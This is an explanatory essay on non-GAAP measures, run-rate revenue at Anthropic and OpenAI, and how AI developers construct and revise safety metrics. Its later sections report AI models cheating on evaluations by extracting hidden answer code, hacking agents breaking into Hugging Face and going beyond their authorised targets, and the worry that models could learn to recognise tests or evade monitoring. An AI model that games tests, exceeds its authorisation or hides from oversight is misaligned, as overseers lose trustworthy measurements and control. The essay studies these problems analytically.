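The rule did not cause all of this. It took effect amid a wave of accounting scandals and alongside the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley, which would have made managers cautious anyway. Accounting standards were also changing. From 2002 companies no longer had to amortize goodwill, so one of the most common exclusions disappeared from the official accounts. From 2005 they had to count stock pay as an expense, which gave them something new to exclude. Kolev and his colleagues checked whether the goodwill change explained their finding about the companies that stopped, and it does not appear to.

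In the same study, other exclusions improved after the intervention, but special items got worse, in that they predicted more future expense than before. Managers had probably moved ordinary costs into them. For example, a company with regular staff turnover might put its normal severance pay into a restructuring charge. "Restructuring" looks more respectable in a reconciliation than "ordinary severance pay", so the table gives managers a reason to use that label. Special items were also poorer at companies that had switched to them from other exclusions, which fits this explanation.

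A statistical pattern of this kind cannot show who moved which cost. DXC's merger category shows how costs can be moved within one company, though there was no finding of intent.

The improvement may not have lasted. Ashby and colleagues found 0.242 for 2003–2012, almost the same as Kolev and his colleagues' 24 cents, but 0.638 for 2013–2023, which is higher than the 55 cents from before the rule. The studies use different samples and different sources for the adjusted figure, so they don't establish that things are now worse than in the days of "pro forma" earnings, though companies have had twenty years to learn which exclusions they can disclose without trouble.

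### One-off gains as a test of motive

When a company leaves a one-off loss out of its adjusted profit, readers can't tell why. An honest manager would do it because the loss is a poor guide to next year's results, but a dishonest one would do it because it raises the profit. Curtis and colleagues realised that how a company treats one-off gains can reveal the motive. Leaving out a gain makes the adjusted figure more useful but lower, so only an honest manager has a reason to do it.

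The sample contained 1,920 quarterly announcements from 2004 to 2009 in which the company had a one-off gain of at least a penny a share. In about half, the company either gave an EPS figure that excluded the gain or stated the gain's effect per share early in the release. The others emphasised results that included the gain.

The difference affected share prices. When a company was plain about the gain, investors gave it no weight, which is correct for a gain that will not recur. When it was not, they first treated the gain as good news, and the price fell back when the company filed its full report. Investors made this mistake even though about 90% of all the announcements contained enough numbers for a diligent reader to work out earnings without the gain, which is decent evidence for the prominence rule.

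A company that does not point out a gain might have a policy of publishing only GAAP figures. To allow for that, the researchers found 202 cases in which the same company also had a one-off loss of similar size within a year.

| What the company made plain | Share of the 202 cases | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both the gain and the loss | 37.6% | Informative |
| Only the loss | 27.7% | Opportunistic |
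| Neither | 25.2% | Uninformative, perhaps by policy |
| Only the gain | 9.9% | Conservative |

The honest group is the largest, but the opportunistic group still makes up more than a quarter of the total. These labels are not entirely reliable, because a manager who wants to lower expectations and beat them later would also draw attention to a gain.

Gains like these are currently common because technology companies own shares in one another and in AI developers. Nvidia excluded investment gains from its adjusted EPS for the quarter it reported in August 2026, which lowered the figure to $2.22 from $2.46 under GAAP, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Amazon, which reports EPS only under GAAP, had $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from its investments in Anthropic in the first quarter. An earlier issue of FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) notes that Amazon highlighted the gains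 in its release. Meta, which also reports only GAAP EPS, stated that its EPS would have been $3.13 lower without a tax benefit. So a company can be open about a one-off gain without headlining a non-GAAP EPS figure.

### Pay, and why motive is hard to prove

Managers may have a personal interest in the adjusted figure. Deloitte lists pay and incentive plans among the reasons companies use non-GAAP measures. If a chief executive's bonus is 1% of adjusted EBITDA, moving $5 million of ordinary costs into an excluded restructuring charge adds $50,000 to the bonus without changing the GAAP result. DXC's business units had much the same incentive when they proposed putting costs in the merger category.

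A bonus plan tied to an adjusted measure is weak evidence of how managers behave under it. A board might choose such a measure for a good reason, such as protecting a new chief executive's bonus from a write-down of her predecessor's acquisition, or because the chief executive asked for an easier target. The published measure could be identical in both cases. To find out whether bonus plans distort what managers exclude, a researcher would need to compare similar companies with different plans. Even then, the companies that picked adjusted targets might already have had more genuine one-off costs.

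Nobody can observe intent directly, as Black and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers look for behaviour that an honest manager would have less reason to show. For example, a company may make an exclusion from its adjusted profit that analysts reject, or its adjusted profit may just meet the forecast when the figure analysts use falls short. Both are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but both can be innocent. The manager may know the business better than the analysts do, and a company that has used the same definition for ten years will sometimes meet a forecast because of that definition.

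When a company says that a measure is useful, the SEC staff sometimes ask which figures its board receives and which ones it uses for planning, according to Deloitte. If the board's quarterly profit figure includes restructuring costs, the company will find it hard to explain why investors should look at one that leaves them out.

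## Company metrics that have no official counterpart

Companies also publish figures that don't measure profit. Streaming services report subscribers, social networks report daily users, and AI developers report annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Regulation G does not cover user or subscriber counts, which have no GAAP figure to be reconciled to.

Readers therefore have much less information for adjusting these metrics themselves. In the earlier example, a reader who regarded restructuring as a normal cost could subtract $12 million from adjusted EBITDA. But if a company reports 10 million monthly users and she suspects that many of them opened the app once by accident, she cannot subtract them unless the company chooses to publish how many there were.

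### What the SEC asks for instead

The SEC issued guidance on such metrics on January 30, 2020 (release 33-10751). The guidance covers key performance indicators in management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of a company's report in which managers explain the results. Its examples include same-store sales, daily active users, staff turnover, energy use and the number of data breaches.

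A company should first check whether GAAP or the non-GAAP rules already apply to its metric. The SEC then generally expects the company to define the metric, explain the calculation, and state why the metric is useful to investors and how management uses it. The company should also consider whether investors need to know the assumptions behind the number. For example, a social network with 10 million accounts would count 9.5 million users if it assumes that 5% of accounts are duplicates, but 8.5 million if it assumes 15%.

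The SEC's 2020 guidance on company metrics is stricter about internal use than the staff's position on non-GAAP measures, which managers need not use themselves. The guidance is meant to let investors see the company "through the eyes of management", so the metrics a company discloses should not differ materially from those its managers use to run operations or make strategic decisions. When a metric has no official counterpart, the SEC can therefore check it against the metrics managers use.

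Changes in how a company calculates a metric get the most detailed treatment. Suppose a company counted 8.0 million users last year. This year it also counts people who see its content on partner websites, and reports 10.0 million.

| Users (million) | Last year | This year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 8.0 | 8.2 | 2.5% |
| New method | 9.6 | 10.0 | 4.2% |
| Old method last year, new method this year | 8.0 | 10.0 | 25% |

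If the change is material, the company should consider disclosing how the methods differ, why it switched, and how the switch affects current and earlier figures. If the change is large, it should also consider recalculating last year's number, which here would lower the growth rate from 25% to 4.2%.

In the release, the SEC also reminds companies that they must maintain disclosure controls, which the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify. The SEC later penalised DXC for weak controls on an adjusted profit figure, but such controls are probably needed more for a user count, because no auditor has examined any part of it.

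Most of the guidance is advice on how to meet existing duties. The commissioners issued it themselves, which gives it more standing than a staff interpretation, but much of it only lists what companies "should consider". A company that ignored it would break the law only if its report was misleading or left out something the existing rules required.

The SEC staff have used the release to get companies to include metrics in their formal reports. In one comment letter on JD Supra, the staff noted that a company had mentioned broadcast subscribers, unique users and churn (the rate at which customers leave) on its earnings calls. If managers used these metrics to run the business, the company was to discuss them in its MD&A, with figures for earlier periods, or explain why it need not. The company agreed to add comparative figures for subscribers, churn and average revenue per broadcast subscriber.

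### One month times twelve

The figure that gets the most attention among AI developers is the revenue run rate, also called annualized revenue. It scales revenue from a short recent period up to a year. A company with revenue of $20 million in December would have a run rate of $240 million.

| Company ($ million) | December × 12 | This year's revenue | Next year's, if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
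| Earns 20 every month | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Adds 1 a month, from 9 in January to 20 in December | 240 | 174 | 318 |
| Earns 10 a month and 20 each December | 240 | 130 | 130 |

For the growing company, the run rate is a better estimate of next year's revenue than this year's revenue is, though still too low. For the seasonal company, it is nearly double what the business will ever earn in a year. A reader can't tell from the run rate alone which kind of company she is looking at.

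The length of the period matters too. If customers use $10 million of a service every day, a 365-day year brings in $3,650 million. Multiplying January's revenue by twelve gives $3,720 million, and multiplying February's gives $3,360 million, although the business hasn't changed. A company that multiplies revenue from the latest 28 days by 13 gets $3,640 million at any time of year. Every 28-day period also contains exactly four weekends, which helps if most customers are offices.

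### Anthropic's run rate

Anthropic's registration statement, public since October 26, 2026, defines run-rate revenue as usage fees from the preceding 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026) reported.

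Anthropic left the October run rate blank in its first amendment and filled it in on November 10, at about $81 billion. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) summarises the company's cautions about the figure. Nobody outside the company has verified it, holidays can push it up or down, and investors should treat it neither as a prediction nor as a substitute for GAAP revenue. Anthropic also warned that its growth would slow, possibly sharply. The definition and the cautions are good by the standards of the 2020 guidance.

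The October run rate is still far from any official figure. Anthropic's GAAP revenue was $4.59 billion for 2025, including $2.55 billion in the first nine months, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for the twelve months to September 30 was therefore about $35.3 billion, less than half the run rate. Most of the gap is due to growth, since the company was a fraction of its present size for part of those twelve months. A fairer comparison is with the third quarter alone, when revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $67.8 billion at an annual rate.

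National Law Review objected that the financial statements end on September 30 and the run rate on October 31, so investors would be comparing revenue figures that differ in both period and method. Using a September 30 run rate removes the difference in period. Ehsan calculated that run rate at about $71 billion, while NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* attributed the same figure to the company's own disclosures. That run rate was about $3 billion above the quarter's annualized revenue.

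Nobody outside the company can break that $3 billion down with these figures. Some of it may come from September being busier than July, and some from differences between the fees Anthropic charged and the revenue it recorded under GAAP. Anthropic could explain part of the amount by publishing GAAP revenue for the same 28 days beside the fees it counted and listing the differences in dollars. Only the multiplication has no official counterpart, and readers can check that themselves.

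Such a table would not show one problem that Anthropic has acknowledged. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include rival AI labs training their models on Claude's answers. If the same share applied in October, $4 billion to $6 billion of the run rate depended on customers Anthropic might cut off. GAAP revenue also includes those sales, so they would not appear among the differences between the two figures, just as the lease gain at Trump Hotels would not.

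Readers can also test old run rates against later revenue. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) gave a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Both would have been far too low as forecasts. The $9 billion figure was about twice 2025 revenue, but Anthropic earned more than three times that figure in the first nine months of 2026. The May figure was well below annualized third-quarter revenue.

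That record comes from a boom and may not hold. Revenue grew nearly 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raised the possibility that demand for the company's products was nearing saturation. If usage fell, a run rate based on a good month would overstate the following year's revenue, as it does for a seasonal business.

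Anthropic's other metrics involve similar choices. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Net revenue retention measures how existing customers' spending has changed. Suppose a company had two customers who each spent $1 million last year, and one has left while the other now spends $9 million. Retention is 450% if the company counts both customers and 900% if it counts only the one who stayed, so readers need the definition to interpret the figure.

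### OpenAI's run rate

OpenAI has no public registration statement, so it has not had to define its figure in one. It announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). It later postponed its share sale until 2027. Outsiders know about its sales mainly from selected company statements and press reports, which are less reliable than audited accounts.

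Reuters reported on October 19 that OpenAI was pitching investors on annualized revenue of $50 billion and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Its sales in the first three quarters were $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion, according to figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Its full-year revenue target for 2026 was $35 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in cash.ch's *Presse* (2026).

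These figures are compatible. The first three quarters add up to $22.4 billion, so OpenAI would need $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its $35 billion target, which is about $50 billion at an annual rate. If December were the strongest month, its run rate could be higher. A headline writer could therefore describe OpenAI as a $35 billion, $50 billion or $70 billion business, depending on which figure they used.

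Comparing the two companies is harder still because they record some sales differently. When Anthropic sells through certain cloud marketplaces, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud provider's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. Both companies follow GAAP, Financial Express noted, citing Axios. A run rate based on this revenue multiplies the difference by twelve or thirteen.

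Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, told an interviewer that tokens, the small units of text that models process, were a better measure than revenue. He has a point, because a developer that halves its price and doubles its volume earns the same revenue while processing twice as many tokens. But he also said that OpenAI was gaining share in tokens at a time when it was behind in revenue, which suggests that investors, too, choose metrics that suit them.

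### Bringing company measures into the official system

Accounting bodies and regulators have tried to bring company measures closer to official ones. The most ambitious attempt is IFRS 18, which the International Accounting Standards Board issued in April 2024 for accounting periods starting in 2027 or later. It creates a category called management-defined performance measures, such as adjusted operating profit. These are subtotals of income and expenses that international standards do not already specify and that a company uses in public communications outside its accounts to convey management's view of its overall performance.

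A company must put all such measures in a single note to its financial statements. For each one, it must explain the calculation and why the measure is useful, reconcile it to the closest official subtotal, and give the tax effect of every adjustment. It must also explain any change. Much of this resembles Regulation G, except that an auditor examines the reconciliation. The auditor does not decide whether the company was right to leave out a cost, but could ask for evidence that the costs on a line fit the label, which was the weakness at DXC.

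However, IFRS 18 covers only measures of profit. Its definition excludes subscriber counts, free cash flow, and measures made up only of revenue, such as a run rate. A company could have its adjusted profit audited and still report its number of users on any basis it liked.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, took an approach closer to the SEC's. Its guidelines on alternative performance measures have applied since July 2016 to prospectuses and to the information that listed companies must publish. Under the guidelines, companies should define their measures, label them meaningfully, reconcile them to the official ones, provide comparative figures, use a consistent method over time, and give their own measures no more prominence than the official ones. The guidelines too exclude non-financial measures such as the number of subscribers.

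In the United States, the FASB issued an invitation to comment in November 2024, asking whether it should define common financial performance indicators, such as EBITDA and free cash flow, and whether companies should disclose them in their accounts. This early step doesn't commit the board to anything. A common definition would let readers compare companies directly, but it would fit some businesses poorly. For instance, a 28-day window suits a business that charges for usage but gives investors little information about one that sells three-year contracts.

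The FASB asked about financial indicators, so its question did not cover user counts either. All three efforts work best for figures that are already close to those in the financial statements, and none creates an official count where none existed.

### Atkins and the case for leaving it to the market

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants fewer prescribed disclosures. In July 2026 he spoke favourably of a "materiality overlay" for Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules (Atkins, 2026, *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*). This would let companies omit required items that were not material to their investors. He expected market forces to bring out whatever else investors wanted, and said this already happens "to some extent" when companies publish non-GAAP measures and key performance indicators tailored to their business. He was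 giving his own views, not the commission's.

Atkins's complaint about length is easy to believe. Anthropic's prospectus ran to nearly 440 pages, 93 of them on risk factors, and a reader could easily miss its cautions about run-rate revenue. Atkins also argued that a requirement producing useful information today may stop doing so as businesses change. He is right that companies volunteer metrics, as Anthropic did when it gave out a run rate months before it filed publicly.

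Critics of lighter rules reply that voluntary figures are hard to compare. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, made this argument in August 2020 when she voted against an earlier loosening of Regulation S-K. She said leaving disclosure to each company's judgment of what is material had not given investors consistent and comparable information, particularly about climate risk. Another problem is that management makes this judgment, so if it wrongly omits something as immaterial, outsiders may never learn that there was anything to question.

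The history of non-GAAP measures supports the critics on comparability, since companies volunteered tailored profit figures but Congress had to order the reconciliation to GAAP. An overlay on Regulation S-K would not by itself remove the duty to reconcile, because Regulation G is separate. It could still affect Item 10(e) and the MD&A rules, which are both part of Regulation S-K.

For metrics with no official counterpart, current policy is already close to what Atkins recommends. Under the 2020 guidance, the metrics a company must disclose depend on materiality rather than a fixed list. The guidance has helped produce clear definitions, at least from companies that file with the SEC, but investors still cannot properly compare the run rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

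## How AI developers choose and define their safety metrics

Unlike a run rate, which at least starts from fees that a company has charged, a safety score starts from a test that the AI developer has usually chosen itself. If a system card reports that a model gave harmful help in 1% of cases, that figure depends on at least eight choices, and a developer could defend more than one option for each.

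| Choice | Options a developer could defend |
|---|---|
| Test | A public benchmark, or one the developer wrote |
| Model version | A late version from training, or the one customers get |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitoring off, or on |
| Harness (the software around the model) | A plain common interface, or the product's own tools and memory |
| Attempts | One try per task, or success in any of several |
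| Scoring | Cheating counts as failure, as success, or not at all |
| Grader | Human experts, an answer key, or another AI model |
| Threshold for concern | A number, or a judgment in words |

With two options for each choice there are 256 ways to produce the figure, though many of them would give similar results.

The meaning of a safety metric can depend on whether the developer tests the model alone or with its filters. Suppose a model complies with 20% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter stops 95% of those answers before the user sees them. The rate is 20% without the filter and 1% with it. The 1% rate applies to ordinary customers, but the 20% rate applies to anyone who steals the model or gets around the filter.

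The choice of grader can affect a reported harm rate as much as the choice of model. If 100 out of 10,000 answers are harmful, a grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 189 answers (90 + 99). A grader that also catches 90% but wrongly flags only 0.1% will flag about 100, so the same model looks nearly twice as dangerous under the first grader.

A score that allows several attempts can fit a wide range of single-try success rates, and the difference matters when an attacker can try only once before the victim notices. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If the attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, the model succeeds about 70% of the time on a single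 try (1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992). If it always solves 99.2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its single-try success rate is also 99.2%.

### One model, three time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to complete them. It then estimates each model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

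| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

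METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, because a model that copies the answer has not done the task. Counting it as a success can also be justified, because someone planning a cyberattack would not care about the rules, and a model that breaks into the test software has shown a relevant skill. Excluding these runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

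METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the headline figure.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

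### The same model with and without its memory

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently a model solves the games compared with human players. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain and identical for every model so that it can compare models from different companies.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to how the test harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI reran the public games with a setup that kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, as its own products do, and Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to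 38.3%.

OpenAI has a good argument for testing the model with its memory, because customers use it that way and a test without memory understates what they are buying. ARC Prize also has a good argument, because when a developer tunes the harness to its own model, the results can no longer be compared with those of other models. ARC Prize tested Astra both ways when it came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

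| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best results were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, but the harness alone does not explain the gap, because the reasoning effort also differs. The harness adds between 36 and 81 points, depending on the effort. The score rises 81.1 points from the standard harness at low effort (17.5%) to OpenAI's features at maximum effort (98.6%). The harness accounts for 80.5 of those points if one changes it first, and for 35.9 if one changes the effort first.

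A developer could publish the whole table, as ARC Prize did, but it could not honestly report the harness's effect as a single line item, the way a company reports a restructuring cost.

Mixing scores from the two harnesses makes comparisons over time misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The proper comparison uses Astra's score on the standard harness, 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

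ARC Prize now plans to publish both results on its leaderboard and label each one. Readers will see a common figure next to the one the developer prefers, roughly as they do for profits under Regulation G, although no rule requires ARC Prize to do this.

### Why a low score can flatter

ARC-AGI-3 and the time horizon measure what a model can do, not harm. They matter for safety because developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks a dangerous ability, and that argument fails if the test understates the ability.

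In financial reporting, managers usually want the higher figure, so readers know to watch for inflated numbers. An AI developer wants a high score when it is selling the model, but a low one when the score decides whether it must delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer's threshold for concern on a hacking test is 50%, and its model scores 40% with a plain harness and 75% with the tools and memory that customers get. Testing with the plain harness, the kind OpenAI objected to for puzzle games, would keep the model below the threshold.

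METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Seven of those nine also committed to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. The policies of the other two, xAI and Magic, relied most heavily on numerical benchmarks, where a weak test is most harmful.

### From a score to a risk level

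Most developers describe their thresholds in words. In the policies METR compared, OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons meant giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's comparable level meant giving people with a basic technical background significant help to create, obtain or deploy such weapons.

The choice of baseline can change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 25% could with the tools anyone can use today, and 30% could with a new model. The model adds 20 percentage points measured against 2021 but only 5 measured against today. The smaller figure is a fair estimate of what this release changes, but if every developer measured against current tools, each could release a slightly more dangerous model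 than the last and report only a small increase.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all weaken together.

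These scores reflect what companies had written down, which may be less than they do in practice. Microsoft said it defines its thresholds in words because this offers flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is reasonable for a young field, but it also means two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

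### Tests that only the developer can run

Standard tests cannot cover everything, and some of the most useful safety measures come from developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. When it announced the model Astra in September, OpenAI reported that another model, Sol, had gone beyond its target 48% of the time and that Astra had never done so.

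A standards body would probably have needed far longer than two months to produce such a test. But OpenAI also chose the tasks and decided what counted as going too far. The sentence that gives the two figures specifies that Sol ran without its production safeguards but not whether Astra did. If Astra's safeguards were on, some of the improvement may have come from them rather than from the model.

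The number of trials also matters. Having no failures in 30 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, while having none in 300 rules out a rate much above 1%.

Even a well-run test of this kind can be hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour because OpenAI's monitoring could evidently catch it. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A fall from 48% to 0% is probably good news, but unlike a falling cost in a company's accounts, it could also occur because the model had learned to recognise the test.

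Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, makes a broader case for in-house evidence. It argues that public benchmarks can show that a model is good at research tasks, but that people need evidence from inside the companies to see how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic is right that outsiders do not see who or what wrote a company's code or ran its experiments, but for the same reason they cannot easily check a company's figures on the subject.

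Anthropic's paper also describes how quickly AI systems improved on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Their success rate went from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. While accounting standards can stay useful for decades, a fixed AI benchmark may stop distinguishing between models soon after everyone has agreed to use it, so developers will always need newer tests of their own.

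A common test would also work poorly for safeguards. One company may filter every answer, while another limits who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Each developer knows where its own defences are likely to fail, and it can test those points without publishing instructions for attackers. The resulting score is useful even though nobody could compare it with another company's.

An outside test is not always independent of the developer. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. The research group Epoch AI built the test, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for its development and had apparently told Epoch not to disclose this until the day of the announcement. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but readers might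 have treated the score more cautiously had they known that OpenAI had funded the test.

### Scores that moved after publication

AI developers can change figures after publishing them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had changed several results in its announcement of Astra since first publishing it on September 3. OpenAI made five changes, according to TNW's account of Forlini's findings. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later went back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, dropped from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%.

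OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That variation could explain the change in the hallucination rate, even though the rate halved, but not a drop of nearly ten points in a competitor's score. The changes mostly favoured OpenAI, but two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to state what changed when they revise a published figure, much as the SEC expects of a company that changes how it calculates a metric.

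Readers could not check the hallucination rate that OpenAI reported in Astra's system card. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI had not given even the number of test items. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, reported a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra on its own knowledge benchmark. The two tests differ, so the results do not contradict each other.

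The choice of definition alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 50 and responds "I don't know" to the other 50. Its wrong answers are 5% of all the questions, but 50% of those it failed to get right. A developer that published the 5% without the definition would report a true number that readers could easily misunderstand.

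### Changes to the safety frameworks

Companies also revise the frameworks in which they set thresholds and promise tests. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions Zhu traced in full came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes.

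| What the company's account did | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned that kind of commitment, but not what had changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

The share of undisclosed changes is therefore 64% if vague mentions count as undisclosed and 30% if they do not. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. The new version dropped the 2x and the dates, and the announcement vaguely described the thresholds as "sharpened". Meta disclosed a bigger change more plainly, stating in its changelog that the response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

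Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The twelve include four that xAI published without any account of the changes. In one of its revisions, xAI replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk.

Companies fully announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30% of those that weakened one. The difference nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure, since companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether. They seem to have mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but less clearly. Although the gap in full announcements looks like selective reporting, Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they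 have added.

The coding method is another limit. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the first round and then reviewed the results, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty changes. They agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material. On whether the company had announced it, agreement was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below the 0.667 usually required even for tentative conclusions.

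An earlier round of Zhu's coding put the two rates at 67% and 53%, so the 64% figure is fairly stable, but the 30% figure depends heavily on where the coder draws the line. Safety scores depend on their graders in the same way.

Anthropic has shown that fuller disclosure is practical. For five of its seven revisions, it published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. It did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes in that revision and judged that Anthropic's long written explanation fully identified only 28 of them. Laws in California and the EU now require some account of such changes, but not a complete list.

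### Missing detail and selective reporting

Much of what looks suspicious in AI reporting is simply missing information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the minimum settings needed to repeat the test, including the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. At least one setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For tests of AI agents, the record never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's time and resources.

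Where developers and outside testers had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may come from the collection process, which relies on standard databases and leaderboards and could miss a setting mentioned only in the details of a system card. But a reader who consulted those databases would not find the missing settings either.

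The missing settings matter most when results disagree. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. The researchers could compare several organisations' scores on the same metric in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether these differences came from different harnesses, mistakes or random variation in the models' answers.

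Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, with 0.8% of their results coming only from the developer, compared with 15.1% for agent tests. This is encouraging, but the study covers named benchmarks in public collections, so it probably tells us little about private tests like the one OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident.

Documents for models that anyone can download have similar gaps. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters had some safety information, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of a test. These models come from many kinds of developers, so the finding applies only loosely to the frontier companies.

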